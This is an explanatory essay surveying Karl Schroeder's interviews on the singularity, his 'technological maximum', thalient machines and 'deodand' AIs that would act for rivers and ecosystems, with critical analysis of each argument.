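# Karl Schroeder's interviews on AI, agency and posthuman futures

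## Who is Karl Schroeder, and what interviews are on record?

Karl Schroeder (born 1962) is a Canadian science fiction writer and a consultant in strategic foresight, which means he helps governments, armies and companies think through possible futures. He comes from Brandon, Manitoba, and lives in Toronto. Since the early 2000s, interviewers have asked him about artificial intelligence, what might come after human beings, and whether a river or a forest could own property and defend its own interests. The interviews appeared in small magazines, on blogs and podcasts, and on a conference stage. Some are available as full text, but many exist only as recordings with a few lines of description.

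In these discussions, agency means the capacity to act in the world to pursue one's own interests, whether or not the actor is human or alive. Corporations can already own things and sign contracts, and in Lightspeed's *Karl Schroeder*, the transcript of a 2014 podcast, Schroeder asked why the law should not treat ecosystems, rivers and mountains as persons too. The technological singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or strange for people to foresee. Schroeder associates the idea chiefly with fellow science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. "Posthuman" describes beings or societies descended from humans but no longer human in body, mind or way of life.

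Foresight is the practice of preparing for several plausible futures through scenarios, rather than predicting one. In *Mennonite in the Solar System*, by Perlmutter and Giesbrecht (2006), Schroeder said that people meet in workshops, brainstorm and write a set of scenarios, which then serve as contingency plans. In the 2014 podcast, he said that consultants on a commercial project look for the uncertainties that could most affect a client, explore them with the client, find strategies that would work in a variety of futures, and help to carry them out. He added that anyone who claims to predict the future "is either crazy or lying". In VCTB's *Sense of Wonder*, a blog interview from late 2006, he declined the title of futurist and called futurism a "guru-driven form of institutional prophecy". He later adopted the title, introducing himself as an author and futurist in Newman-Stille's *Interview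 With Karl Schroeder*.

### Career and consulting

Schroeder has more than once traced his habit of looking at society from outside to his Mennonite upbringing. In the excerpts that make up Locus' *Karl Schroeder* (2003), he described a community that distrusted politics and cities yet expected each member to think out moral questions alone. His mother had published two novels, so he saw writing as an ordinary occupation, and he started at 14. He wrote a couple of early novels for the commercial market, but they did not sell. He wrote *Ventus*, his first solo book, to please himself, and the editor David Hartwell encouraged him after seeing drafts. Schellenberg and Switzer's *Interview with Karl Schroeder* (December 2002), the earliest interview on record, adds that during these years he had helped found SF Canada, a national writers' association, taught science fiction writing at a college,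 and worked as a technical writer.

Schroeder said in 2009 that he came to his second profession through the army. According to his website, the army's Directorate of Land Strategic Concepts hired him in spring 2005 to dramatise a future military scenario. The army had held a series of foresight workshops and had "stacks of papers" to show for them, he explained in io9's *Karl Schroeder Talks About Futurism vs. Science Fiction*, but it needed something a four-star general could take in. He wrote *Crisis in Zefra*, a 27,000-word story about Canadian peacekeepers preparing an invented African city-state for its first democratic vote while fighting an insurgency. A second commission, *Crisis in Urlia*, concerns military command and control. Sources differ on its date. Danaylov (2020), in *Futurist Karl Schroeder on Foresight and Strangemaking COVID19*, gives 2011, whereas Schroeder said in 2014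 that he had done the work about five years earlier and that the book was only then coming out.

According to a 2012 biography on Danaylov's site, Schroeder began foresight work in 2003, two years before *Zefra*. By 2006 he had taken part in studies of Canadian health care, education, social trends and the future of the military. He then went back to school. While a student, he told io9 that he wanted to become "a professional forecaster able to make rigorous predictions", which conflicts with how he defined foresight in 2006 and 2014. He completed a master's degree in Strategic Foresight and Innovation at OCAD University in Toronto in 2011. By 2014 he was one of the futurists at Idea Couture, a consultancy with very large corporate clients. According to his website, he now has his own consultancy and chairs the Canadian node of the Millennium Project, a foresight organisation active in 50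 nations.

### The novels behind the conversations

Interviewers usually approached Schroeder's ideas through a novel, and he often referred to one in his answers. *Ventus* (2000) is set on a planet that an artificial intelligence has terraformed, or made fit for life. The system consists of tiny machines spread throughout the ecosystem. When human colonists arrive, it fails to recognise them and reduces them to Stone Age conditions. FactorDaily, an Indian technology site whose columnist Gautham Shenoy interviewed Schroeder about the book, explains that the machine minds in charge, called the Winds, have built their own model of the universe and lost the ability to communicate with people. The novel introduced "thalience", Schroeder's word for a system that speaks from its own perspective rather than echoing its makers.

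In *Permanence* (2002), a space adventure, a young protagonist discovers an ancient starship, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Schroeder, Karl*. The novel's underlying biological idea is that intelligence may be a passing phase, which a species loses once it no longer needs to think to survive. On Boing Boing, Schroeder's friend and co-author Cory Doctorow described a cult in the novel that tries to keep humans from turning into mindless spacefarers who "build space-ships like beavers build dams".

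In *Lady of Mazes* (2005), people live inside augmented reality, computer-generated sights and sounds laid over the physical world. Each society bans some technologies and requires others, so a medieval culture and a modern one can occupy the same place without noticing each other. Schroeder used the book to explore his thesis that technology is legislation, meaning introducing a technology changes society as passing a law does. Five adventure novels followed between 2006 and 2012, all about Virga, an enormous weightless balloon of air whose inhabitants use simple machines while a far more advanced "artificial nature" surrounds them.

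In *Lockstep* (2014), nobody can travel faster than light. The people of thousands of small, cold worlds hibernate for 30 years, wake together for a month, and go back to sleep, so a traveller who spends decades in transit misses nothing at home. The hero hibernates 14,000 years longer than planned and finds that his brother and sister, who have lived through only 40, rule the system. Outside it, civilisations and "transhuman entities" have come and gone many times. Schroeder told Kirkus Reviews that the arrangement is also a metaphor for how people in power become insulated, since the founders have experienced the least history of anyone.

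*Stealing Worlds* (2019) is set in a near-future America suffering from climate change. Its characters play live-action games in virtual and mixed reality, some of which have their own working economies. The book also contains AIs that think they are eagles or forests, a subject that comes up in The Science in The Fiction's *Karl Schroeder on Artificial Intelligence and Virtual Reality in 'Stealing Worlds'*. Schroeder uses the term "deodand" for an AI that believes it is a particular natural system and acts in that system's interests.

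### The interviews and what they can support

Interviews published in full are the best evidence of what Schroeder thinks, because a reader can follow his reasoning and see the question that prompted it. Transcripts of spoken interviews are nearly as good but contain errors. Lightspeed's transcript of the 2014 podcast, *The Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*, misspells *Ventus*. It also quotes Schroeder as proposing a "distributed economist corporation" for a pod of whales, where he almost certainly said "distributed autonomous corporation", a term then current for a company that runs as code on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). Locus published only excerpts online, without the questions, so it is hard to know what he was responding to in a given remark or how he qualified it.

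Most of the podcasts come with a host's summary, which shows which subjects came up but seldom gives Schroeder's reasoning. Danaylov's list of topics for March 2020 includes "why Karl thinks that AI is a bit of a red herring", but doesn't include his argument or what AI is supposed to be distracting people from. The 2012 list includes "trans-lionism" and "trans-dogism" without explanation. But Danaylov also printed two longer passages in Schroeder's own words alongside the 2012 episode, one defining the technological maximum and the other defining rewilding. These deserve the same weight as a written interview.

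Summaries can also mislead. Mennenga (2005), in *Cover to Cover #181*, presented *Lady of Mazes* as a book about artificial intelligence, but Schroeder described it, both before and after publication, as centred on the choice of technologies. In *Downloading Tomorrow*, van Rijmenam mixes his own commentary with paraphrase of Schroeder. Only one direct quotation, advising business leaders to read the science fiction of today, is certainly Schroeder's wording. Markwell is more careful and summarises an hour of conversation section by section, but still only at the level of topics.

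Several interviews are undated, so their dates have to be inferred, mostly from their contents. Schroeder told VCTB that a magazine would begin serialising *Queen of Candesce* in March; SF Encyclopedia dates that serial to March 2007, which puts the conversation in late 2006. He spoke to Newman-Stille after finishing his degree in 2011 and before *Lockstep* was published. When the French site ActuSF interviewed him, he was writing the fourth Virga novel, which appeared in 2009. FactorDaily's index of Shenoy's column lists the thalience interview shortly before the year-end pieces of 2017. Markwell and Schroeder discussed generative AI and the collapse in the reputation of NFTs (tradable digital certificates of ownership), so their conversation is very unlikely to predate 2022.

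Schroeder's website is the main guide to his 2019 interviews. He posted an excerpt there from an interview with the World Association of Newspapers and News Publishers, in which he admitted to growing doubts about augmented reality after 20 years of writing about it. *Interviewed on the Bitcoin Podcast*, from the end of that year, lists the subjects of a long conversation about money and technology. OODAcon, a technology and security conference, hosted him in 2022 and released a transcript in 2023.

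| Date | Outlet | Form | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | *Challenging Destiny* (Schellenberg and Switzer) | Full text | The singularity; technology as legislation; early plans for *Lady of Mazes* |
| May 2003 | Locus | Excerpts | Upbringing; *Ventus*; *Permanence* |
| 29 August 2005 | Dragon Page (Mennenga) | Audio, brief summary | *Lady of Mazes* |
| February 2006 | small WORLD podcast (noted on Boing Boing) | Audio | World-building; Mennonite youth |
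| 2006, before October | *Journal of Mennonite Studies* (Perlmutter and Giesbrecht) | Full text | Faith and morality; foresight |
| Late 2006 | Velcro City (VCTB) | Full text | Virga; foresight; objections to the singularity |
| 2009 or shortly before | ActuSF | Text | His fiction, during work on the fourth Virga novel |
| 2009 | io9 | Full text | Army commission; foresight degree; Virga |
| 11 May 2012 | Singularity Weblog (Danaylov) | Audio, summary, two written definitions | The singularity and alternatives to it |
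| Between 2011 and 2014 | Speculating Canada (Newman-Stille) | Full text | Imagination; better collective decision-making |
| 2014 | *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy* (Lightspeed) | Transcript | *Lockstep*; blockchain; rights for nature |
| 2014 | Kirkus Reviews | Article with quotations | *Lockstep*; fiction compared with foresight |
| Late 2017 | FactorDaily | Full text | Thalience; fear of AI |
| January 2019 | World Association of Newspapers and News Publishers (excerpt from Schroeder) | Text | Journalism; augmented reality |
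| December 2019 | Bitcoin Podcast (summary by Schroeder) | Audio, brief summary | *Stealing Worlds*; currencies; optimism |
| 25 March 2020 | Singularity Weblog (Danaylov) | Audio and video, summary | AI; climate; limits and creativity |
| 23 May 2020 | Singularity Weblog (Danaylov) | Audio and video, summary | Foresight; COVID-19 |
| 2022 | OODAcon | Transcript (2023) | Conference session on emerging technology |
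| After 2019 | The Science in The Fiction | Audio, summary | *Stealing Worlds*; AIs that represent nature |
| 2022 or later | Markwell | Recording, summaries by section | Deodands; digital ownership; trust |
| 2024 | Synthetic Minds (van Rijmenam) | Recording, paraphrase | Foresight in business; governance |

Shenoy's 2017 interview is the only long written statement of Schroeder's views on machine intelligence between the *Geek's Guide* transcript and OODAcon, and it is mostly about thalience. Any comparison between his earlier and later positions therefore has to rely heavily on what he said in 2014, 2020 and 2022, and for 2020 the sources are Danaylov's summaries and the few lines Danaylov quotes. The table also omits an "EcoGeek of the Week" interview, a conversation titled *Beyond Prediction* and a 2009 talk on rewilding, all of which are listed on the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical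 page, *Karl Schroeder, M.A.*

No interview from 2025 or 2026 has been found. The closest substitute is Schroeder's newsletter, *Unapocalyptic*, where he wrote in March 2025 that the singularity is "a ridiculous idea" and proposed the technological maximum instead.

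## Why does he reject the singularity, and what does he expect instead?

Schroeder built his case against the singularity piece by piece, starting from evolution. His main opponent, Vinge, also started there. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out actions in their heads first. He expected machines more intelligent than humans to outpace people by a similar margin. Such machines could also build even more intelligent ones, taking less time each round, which would produce "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

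For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essential part of the singularity. Other accounts put more weight on a growth curve, and Schroeder's 2006 objections name the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of that version. *Thought Experiments* (2005), an interview with Kurzweil in Asimov's Science Fiction, opens by describing progress that doubles every eighteen months, then every twelve, then every ten, once human thought runs at the pace of improving microchips. Some of Schroeder's objections apply to the growth curve but not to Vinge's argument.

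### Crocodiles and toolmakers

In the 2003 Locus excerpts, Schroeder linked the singularity to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy is old enough to hold many spacefaring civilisations but shows no sign of any. He said that asking how viable an organism is makes both clearer. A species that has to use technology, he argued, is "obviously unfit" for the place where it lives. People can build a city in a swamp, but the crocodiles will return once it burns down. He therefore saw a technological species as nearly the opposite of evolution's high point.

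ActuSF's *Interview de Karl Schroeder VO*, from a few years later, gives his argument more fully. Tools give a species an advantage when it moves into a new ecological niche, but if it stays there, direct adaptation always works better than tools. Toolmakers therefore spread quickly across many worlds, and on each one a species that needs no tools eventually replaces them. Schroeder added that bursts of innovation are "extremely brief" and that for most of the past 100,000 years people have lived with technologies they already had. He was explaining the world of *Permanence*, so "always" describes a law of the novel, although he had told Locus that the general argument was his own take on the paradox.

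The same rule underlies the novel's idea that intelligence is a passing phase. One character reasons that awareness evolved to handle unforeseen situations, and that whatever a species masters becomes instinct, as throwing did for humans. A species that mastered physics as thoroughly could keep its machines running without thinking. If that is right, intelligence has no higher stage to reach, and it would be wrong to expect it to lead to a singularity.

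The first step is weak. A beaver needs its dam, but that doesn't make it unfit for rivers, because the dam is part of how it fits. The timescales also differ. The crocodiles win over thousands or millions of years, while Vinge was writing about the next few decades, so a civilisation could go through a singularity and still lose to the crocodiles much later.

### Ćirković's reply and Schroeder's revision

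Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, took the idea seriously and wrote about it twice. In *Permanence*, an essay named after the novel, he called it an "adaptationist" solution to Fermi's paradox, because it treats intelligence as a trait like any other, which natural selection keeps only while it is useful. He noticed that the faster a species evolves, the sooner it loses its intelligence, so rapid progress offers no escape. But he saw no reason why a civilisation that understood the danger could not plan against it. It could build "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each ready to take over when the last one failed, and keep adding more.

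In *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (2005), Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov developed the criticism and concluded that the solution was "ultimately quite unlikely". They argued that culture and technology need not evolve by natural selection, since people change them on purpose, and that machines might become the dominant form of intelligence. The solution also assumes that there is a finite amount to master. If knowledge has no end, thinking never stops being useful.

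Two of their objections concern astronomy. Earth-like planets in the galaxy are on average about 6.4 billion years old, compared with 4.6 billion for Earth, so many civilisations could have had a head start of nearly two billion years. Toolmakers everywhere would have to rise and decline on that timetable. The second objection is that large structures outlast their builders. A civilisation that stayed at its peak for a few million years would have time to surround its star with energy collectors, known as a Dyson shell, and the shell would remain visible long after its makers had lost the ability to think. Preliminary searches near the Sun have found none. Ćirković and his co-authors said that no single objection was decisive. The one about planning is the most damaging to Schroeder because it denies that the decline is inevitable.

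In *The Deepening Paradox*, Schroeder (2011) conceded that the critics had not disproved his central contention but had shown that "it's not a show-stopper". A paper by Keith Wiley on self-replicating probes shifted his view further. Even a doomed civilisation could launch such probes, and they would go on exploring without it. By Wiley's conservative estimate, between hundreds and billions of them should be in the solar system now.

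His new answer was that advanced technology becomes indistinguishable from nature. Searches for alien civilisations look for waste heat, waste light and stray signals, and a sufficiently efficient civilisation would emit none. He also used this to argue against the singularity. If civilisations usually ended up building huge computers that consume the resources of whole star systems, astronomers ought to see some, and they don't. He said the argument depends on life being common, and acknowledged that he knew of no comprehensive search for Dyson spheres. But a superintelligence might also be efficient, so the lack of sightings is evidence against wasteful civilisations, whether or not they went through a singularity.

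### Natural selection against thought

By late 2006, Schroeder had a more direct objection. He told VCTB that natural selection seems more capable of originality than conscious thought is, and that human creativity is itself probably an unconscious process of selection. He concluded that ever-widening intelligence was "just not on", and that the future would belong to unconscious processes and to "efficient reproducers, not efficient thinkers".

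If Schroeder is right that originality comes from selection, a computer that runs selection quickly should be extremely original. It can generate variations on a design, test them, keep the best and repeat, without waiting for organisms to live and die. Vinge reasons similarly about faster simulation, so Schroeder's premise helps the case for the singularity more than it hurts it. The narrower point that the process needn't be conscious still counts against Vinge's talk of computers that "wake up", but a runaway requires only that machines get better at designing machines.

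Reproducers and thinkers don't have to be rivals either, since software is easy to copy. In his talk notes, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era and suggested that this might be the most important question for long-term optimism.

Schroeder had told VCTB that he doubted Vinge believed in the singularity any more than he did, and that both of them were mythmakers. Vinge contradicted this in the 2010 notes, where he wrote that he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, on his original schedule. Brand reports in *Non-Singularity scenarios* that Vinge had said the same at the start of a talk about the alternatives.

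### Is change accelerating?

Schroeder's other objection in 2006 was that change is not accelerating. He said the period of greatest change came a hundred years earlier, when in about twenty years his great-grandparents went from a way of life little altered since the Middle Ages to electricity, radio, air travel, running water and modern medicine. He saw nothing comparable under way and thought it unlikely that genetic engineering or nanotechnology would bring it. His evidence is a family history, and twenty years is a short time for all of that to reach most households, but the comparison is still a good reply to anyone who claims that life has been changing faster with every decade. It does little to answer Vinge, who predicted a break once superhuman intelligence exists, because that break could follow a century without acceleration.

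Schroeder was also measuring change in daily life, which is different from AI capability. If AI systems took over much of the research that improves AI, that would be an early form of the feedback Vinge described, and it could go on for some time without changing how a family heats its house or treats an infection. Schroeder could therefore be right about daily life and still be wrong about AI. Inventions also take time to reach homes. Electricity spent decades in laboratories and workshops before it reached most households, so the lack of upheaval at home is weak evidence about what will follow.

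### One lens among many

By 2011 Schroeder was arguing less about whether the singularity would come than about the harm in planning for nothing else. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, an essay first posted on the novelist Charles Stross's blog, Schroeder (2011) called the singularity the new "default future", the one everybody assumes will happen. He compared it to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940. He suggested considering other sets of assumptions alongside it. In the set he proposed, intelligence is not the main driver of change: "consciousness is the passenger, and values are the driver", and physical form determines values. He added that all of this could be wrong and that it wasn't his job to determine whether it was.

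He took the same position in his 2012 interview with Danaylov. In his summary of the interview, Danaylov reports that Schroeder considers the singularity possible but not probable, and quotes him as saying, "Sure, take the singularity – use it – it's a lens." Schroeder then urged listeners to develop other lenses. This is good advice, but it would be sound even if the singularity were the most likely future, so it gives no reason to think the singularity improbable.

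### The technological maximum

Schroeder's most developed alternative is the technological maximum. In the definition that Danaylov printed in 2012, a civilisation reaches it when it has systems that can "rapidly perform natural selection on technological designs". He quoted a character from his Virga novel *The Sunless Countries* to explain why progress would then stop. The reasoning runs as follows:

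1. Everybody has the same, perfect model of physics, so anyone can find out by calculation whether a design would work.
2. Everybody also has enough computing power to test designs very quickly.
3. A person who wants a device specifies what it must do, and the system varies and selects designs until one "pops out".
4. Anyone can therefore duplicate any machine that anyone else invents, and nobody stays ahead.

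The result is a "technological stalemate everywhere in the universe". Schroeder likened it to the biological stalemate on Earth before human beings evolved.

Ten years later he presented the idea at a 2022 conference session, transcribed in OODA Loop's *Matt Devost and Karl Schroeder Discuss The Future of Exponential Innovation* (2023). He began with DALL-E and Midjourney, which make pictures from written prompts. They use diffusion models, which learn from a large library of images how to turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits the words. Schroeder imagined a similar program that had learned from technical plans. A user would type "I want something that toasts my bread" and receive a design for a toaster. He said that once people can summon any device this way, technology has nowhere further to go and change levels off. He left open how far away such a system might be.

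In 2012 the system found designs by selection and checked each against a perfect physics model. The later version drops that check and uses a diffusion model, which imitates the examples it has learned from. Such a model could probably draw a toaster, because people have drawn many, but nothing in the process guarantees that the toaster would work. A machine unlike anything in the library would be even less certain to work. Devost, the interviewer, raised a version of this problem when he asked how he could trust the device to make toast and not give him cancer. A generative model could propose designs and a simulator could reject the bad ones, but the claim that anyone can get any device depends on the simulator.

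Even if the plateau is real, it does not rule out a singularity. Vinge, replying to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, agreed that his version "does not imply that anything become 'infinite'". Technology could advance very quickly and then level off, and people living through the climb would see what Vinge described. The climb might be very short. The interviewer in 3:AM's *time will tell* mentioned a "hard takeoff" of about 100 hours, compared with a soft one lasting years or decades. Schroeder's own image for 2022 has the same shape, with two booms and then a flat line.

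Schroeder's system could even cause the climb, because somebody would sooner or later ask it for a faster computer or a better design system. The plateau in Vinge's 1993 essay has the opposite cause. Hardware stops improving because people fail to automate design. Vinge expected a runaway where design is automatic. In his 2010 notes, he listed *The Sunless Countries*, with its dust motes that can evolve an aircraft on request, under one of the paths to the singularity.

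The stalemate also begins only once everybody has the same tools. Whoever got the physics model first could use it alone for a while, perhaps long enough to stop anyone else from getting it. Even then, two rivals who can both design a weapon are not equal if one has more factories, energy or computing power. Schroeder compares the stalemate to life before humans, but that stalemate ended when one species found a faster way to solve problems. The technological maximum is a good argument that invention cannot accelerate for ever, but a much weaker one that the approach to the limit will be gradual or that power at the limit will be evenly spread.

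### Posthuman lives

Schroeder has said little in interviews about what people might become. He told io9 in 2009 that *Lady of Mazes* had proposed "a new model of what it means to be human", but he did not say what the model was. He also said that anyone writing about the effects of cognitive science must be ready for a "radically new vision" of the person. He planned to explore this through a programmer from the slums of India and a Midwestern housewife who burns down her house and runs away. His choice of characters suggests that he had in mind a change in how people understand themselves, which ordinary people could undergo without becoming superhuman. What he told ActuSF fits that reading. He said that cognitive science would probably prove more revolutionary than any field so far, because it promises answers to questions that people had left to religion, and that "wars will be fought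 over this stuff".

The 2012 conversation with Danaylov also covered transhumanism, "inhumanism", "trans-lionism" and "trans-dogism". The last two terms are unexplained in the summary, and might refer to improving other animals or to people taking on animal lives, or be a joke about transhumanism's attachment to the human.

*Lockstep* gives a more concrete, though fictional, picture. Schroeder told Lightspeed in 2014 that in the novel "rogue A.I.s become godlike and devour everything", and the hibernating worlds then wake up and rebuild human civilisation, repeatedly, over tens of thousands of years. Superhuman intelligence arrives in this future but doesn't last, and the slow sleepers in places nobody else wants outlive it.

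## What does he mean by giving agency to machines and to nature?

In the 2014 Lightspeed transcript, Schroeder asked whether an artificial intelligence that can look at the world, find problems and try to solve them on its own is still "your own hand in the puppet" or something independent. He wrote *Ventus* partly to answer that question, and he calls the independent kind thalient. Project Hieroglyph's *Featured Contributor*, a profile from an anthology project he wrote for, specifies that a thalient system would generate its own categories for understanding the world.

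The novel shows why categories matter. On his website, Schroeder explained that the planet's designers wanted tiny machines in every object to identify it and tell settlers what they could use it for. Flint would offer itself for making fire, and mint for eating. To do this, the machines had to invent categories, and they put the settlers in a category too when they arrived. The settlers thought the system had failed to recognise them. Schroeder thinks it saw them clearly, but not "as they wanted to be seen".

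FoAM's *Thalience* quotes an essay in which he also suggested how someone might build such a system. A robot starts by stacking blocks and knocking them over, and builds a model of physics from the results. Later machines copy themselves across the Moon, compare findings and refine their models. The machines' independence comes from learning through their own experiments, which might lead them to ideas no physicist has had. A language model instructed to speak as a river starts much closer to the puppet, because it has learned about rivers mostly from what people wrote.

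Schroeder told FactorDaily that autonomous aircraft prove objective knowledge is possible. An aircraft's computer uses a theory of aerodynamics that works even when nobody is around, so the theory can't be "merely a human construct". Successful flight shows that the theory is at least partly right about air, but it doesn't make the aircraft thalient, because engineers supplied the theory. Schroeder accepted this point about planetary rovers, which he said simply follow the algorithms people programmed into them.

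Shenoy, the interviewer, asked whether human bias would return when people chose among machine-made models. Schroeder agreed that people would choose, and said that if two models predicted events equally well, people might prefer one for "aesthetic or spiritual reasons". He suggested treating quantum mechanics and relativity this way. Most physicists, though, treat the conflict between those theories as a sign that something is missing. The freedom he describes is also narrow, since it exists only where the models agree about what will happen. For example, people couldn't use taste to choose between two models of a river that predict different floods.

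In the 2003 excerpts in Locus, Schroeder said thalience "may be completely spurious but served the purpose of the novel". By 2017 he was calling it a thought experiment meant as the basis for real experiments, and he had found allies in the speculative realists, philosophers who hold that reality exists apart from its relation to human minds.

### Disbelief in "artificial intelligence"

When ActuSF asked Schroeder about Choronzon and 3340, two godlike beings in *Ventus*, he said he no longer believed in "artificial intelligence". He said the two weren't machines, information processors or biological, but belonged to "a fourth category of agency". He called them emergent systems, meaning that their behaviour arises from the interaction of many parts. A few years later, in a 2012 post on his website, he described 3340 as "an idealist AI", so he hadn't given up the term or decided that nothing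 artificial could think.

The FactorDaily interview best shows what he rejects. He said that intelligence always extends across a body, its tools and its social ties, and that there is no "brain in a box" that reaches out to move the world around. He also said that intelligence is always about something, and only that something can be an ally or a threat. He seems to accept that machines can act, but not that a free-standing mind with its own ambitions can exist. Van Rijmenam likewise paraphrases him as saying that AI systems could become autonomous agents with social influence, not mere tools.

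This may be the reasoning behind the "red herring" remark that *Canadian SF Author Karl Schroeder* (Danaylov, 2020) lists without explanation. That is a guess, because no transcript of the two-hour conversation has been found.

More recently, Schroeder (2026) put the puppet question to people in *Where Do You Make the Cut?*, asking readers whether they were each "a person, with agency, or a tool, to be used". He mentioned the worry that people, especially children, are handing their thinking over to ChatGPT, but suggested that the question was becoming urgent for other reasons.

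### The rewilding

If thinking takes place partly outside the head, natural systems can do some of it. Schroeder based the rewilding on this idea in the definition that Danaylov printed in 2012. He wrote that a baseball player chasing a fly ball runs backward, keeping the glove in front of the ball and the arm at a fixed angle to the horizon, instead of calculating where the ball will land. He called such tricks "partial programs".

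He then applied the same reasoning to engineering. A town that needs clean water could use the local wetlands instead of building a treatment plant. He thought people would still build a nuclear power plant if they needed one, but would choose a partnership with a natural system where it gave the same result. That condition is hard to meet because a treatment plant can meet a fixed standard every day, while a wetland's capacity varies with the season and the rainfall. The town might need the plant anyway for weeks when the wetland falls short.

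Schroeder described these relationships as "mutually beneficial", but his examples show only what people gain. The ball gets nothing from the player, and he didn't say what the wetland gets from the town.

### A wallet for the whales

In *Deodands*, a February 2014 post on a forum for the blockchain platform Ethereum, Schroeder (2014) proposed giving a pod of whales or a watershed a bitcoin wallet, so that it could own money, and then a company run by code that follows fixed rules. The company would sell the goods and services that the ecosystem already provides, which would be written into its charter. Schroeder presented the scheme as giving whales the means to save themselves, in place of campaigns by people on their behalf.

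In the podcast, Schroeder used the Toronto Greenbelt as his example. Its wetlands clean the water that flows through the city into Lake Ontario. He said that replacing them with treatment plants would cost "x-number of billion dollars", so the Greenbelt provides a service worth that much. He asked why it shouldn't have its own corporation, since it already provides the service.

The cost of a replacement measures what the city would lose, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay. A water company can cut off a customer who ignores the bill, but the Greenbelt can't stop the water running through it. It would have bargaining power only if a law obliged the city to pay, or if it owned its land and could lease it to someone else. Code can collect a payment and enforce the terms of a sale, but the right to charge has to come from outside the code. Schroeder also didn't say what the whales would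 sell or who would buy it.

Prices also leave out some of what people value in nature. In Schroeder's short story "The Suicide of Our Troubles", a trading scheme makes cleaning up pollution profitable, and AIs that represent slag piles and mercury poisoning look for ways to eliminate themselves. In a reply in Slate, *What if nature could speak for itself* (2020), a journalist objected that capitalism will never value the parts of people's relationship with nature that have no market. For example, if a wetland earns money by filtering water but none from a rare frog, a company that maximises its income might let the frog die out. Schroeder and Markwell later discussed the need to ground all measures of wealth in the real world. That would restrain speculation, but it wouldn't give the frog a monetary value.

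### Deodands

In English law, a deodand was an object, such as an ox-cart, that the law held responsible for someone's death. Schroeder borrowed the word for his AIs that believe they are rivers or forests. In the 2022 conference session that OODA Loop transcribed, he imagined attaching such an AI to a river that is already a legal person, so that the river could litigate and make business deals on its own behalf. Unlike the 2014 company, which only followed its rules, a deodand would act as a "rational actor" and could respond to offers and threats that nobody had planned for.

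Some rivers do have legal personhood. New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui in 2017, and *Unexpected Things that are People* quotes the act, under which the river has "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". The duties and liabilities recall the ox-cart, because a river that can sue can also be sued, perhaps after a flood, and the claimant could then seek the money in its wallet. Schroeder talked about rivers going to court but did not mention that they could lose.

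His own example was the Magpie River in Quebec, which he said "was just granted legal personhood". That status comes from resolutions that the local Innu council and the regional municipality passed in 2021, rather than from an act of a legislature, so its legal basis is less secure than the Whanganui's. Local measures like these can fail in court. Residents of Toledo, Ohio, passed a bill of rights for Lake Erie, and businesses challenged it at once. A judge struck it down in February 2020, writing that "this is not a close call".

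The movement has continued since. According to Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), the Māori politician Teanau Tuiono introduced a bill in New Zealand's parliament in February 2026 to recognise whales as legal persons, and a coalition of Indigenous tribes soon afterwards granted personhood to the Colorado River. The article opposes extending personhood to corporations and chatbots. A deodand could avoid the objection to chatbots, since the river would be the person and the AI only its representative. But somebody with legal authority would have to appoint the AI, and Schroeder doesn't mention this step when he talks about attaching one to a river.

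Schroeder said in 2022 that he was working with a group of technologists and thinkers to build deodands, as part of the Deodands Project. In their later conversation, he and Markwell discussed "proto-deodands" that are already starting to form. They also discussed Viv Games, through which Schroeder and others have been applying the ideas of *Stealing Worlds* and trying to make the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) a place where people solve real problems. Neither interview describes a finished deodand or names a river or forest that has one.

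### Who decides what a river wants?

The Science in The Fiction lists among its topics how to get the AIs in *Stealing Worlds* "to act independently" for beings that have never been able to represent themselves. Independence is difficult because someone has to choose the data, define what counts as the forest, and decide when training has succeeded. If those people determine what the deodand wants, they still control it.

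Schroeder addressed part of this question in the discussion under his 2014 post. He warned against treating animals as if they were human. Nobody can literally ask a plant or a dolphin what it wants, he said, but people can monitor its behaviour and surroundings and work out the conditions in which it would thrive. He wouldn't maximise the happiness of individual animals, because wolves that got all the deer they wanted would soon starve. He thought each system should be free to act until it threatens the larger system that contains it. Mice, for example, live within a forest, which is itself part of a watershed. He added that drawing these boundaries can never be entirely free of politics, and he didn't think that was bad.

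This is a sensible way to manage a forest, but it is also a considerable concession. Measurements can show that a dammed river has fewer salmon and more trout, but they can't determine whether the agent should identify as the river with the dam or the river without it. If politics settles that question, the deodand represents a political decision as well as the river.

Experience with rivers that already have human representatives suggests that the choice of representative matters a great deal. The Whanganui has two custodians, one from the government and one from the Māori. Karsten Brensing, who works on legal personhood for animals and AI systems, argues that a similar court ruling in the Indian state of Uttarakhand failed because the guardians it named were the authorities that had overseen decades of ineffective pollution control. An AI trained by those authorities would probably do no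 better. *I Am the Text. The Text is Me* asks who really holds the Whanganui's rights, and points out that in 2012 the New Zealand government compared the river's personhood to a company's. Everyone knows that people stand behind a company, but a deodand that talks convincingly as a river could make the people behind it harder to see.

Correcting the agent is just as awkward. *Some history some musings and my take*, from the blockchain company IOG, observes that a company run by code needs a way to receive updates, but that appointing a central body to provide them defeats its purpose. A deodand has the same problem, because a ministry that can retrain it can also silence it when it objects to a mine, but if nobody can retrain it, its mistakes are permanent. Schroeder said in 2014 that a code-run company "will never cheat", but such a company can obey its rules and still lose everything.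 Pollock's *Reflections on the Blockchain* recounts how a flaw in one such organisation, The DAO, let a hacker take about $50 million.

It also matters who owns the technology. FoAM, a group that has speculated for years about technology that might let people interact with plants and landscapes, concedes that the use of such technologies has led to "a further concentration of capital and control".

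### How would code know the state of a forest?

A blockchain can check that a payment follows the rules, but it relies on a sensor or a person to report whether a river is clean. Whoever controls that report controls the payment. Programmers call this the oracle problem, and Schroeder told Markwell that it is central to any attempt to build a detailed digital picture of the physical world.

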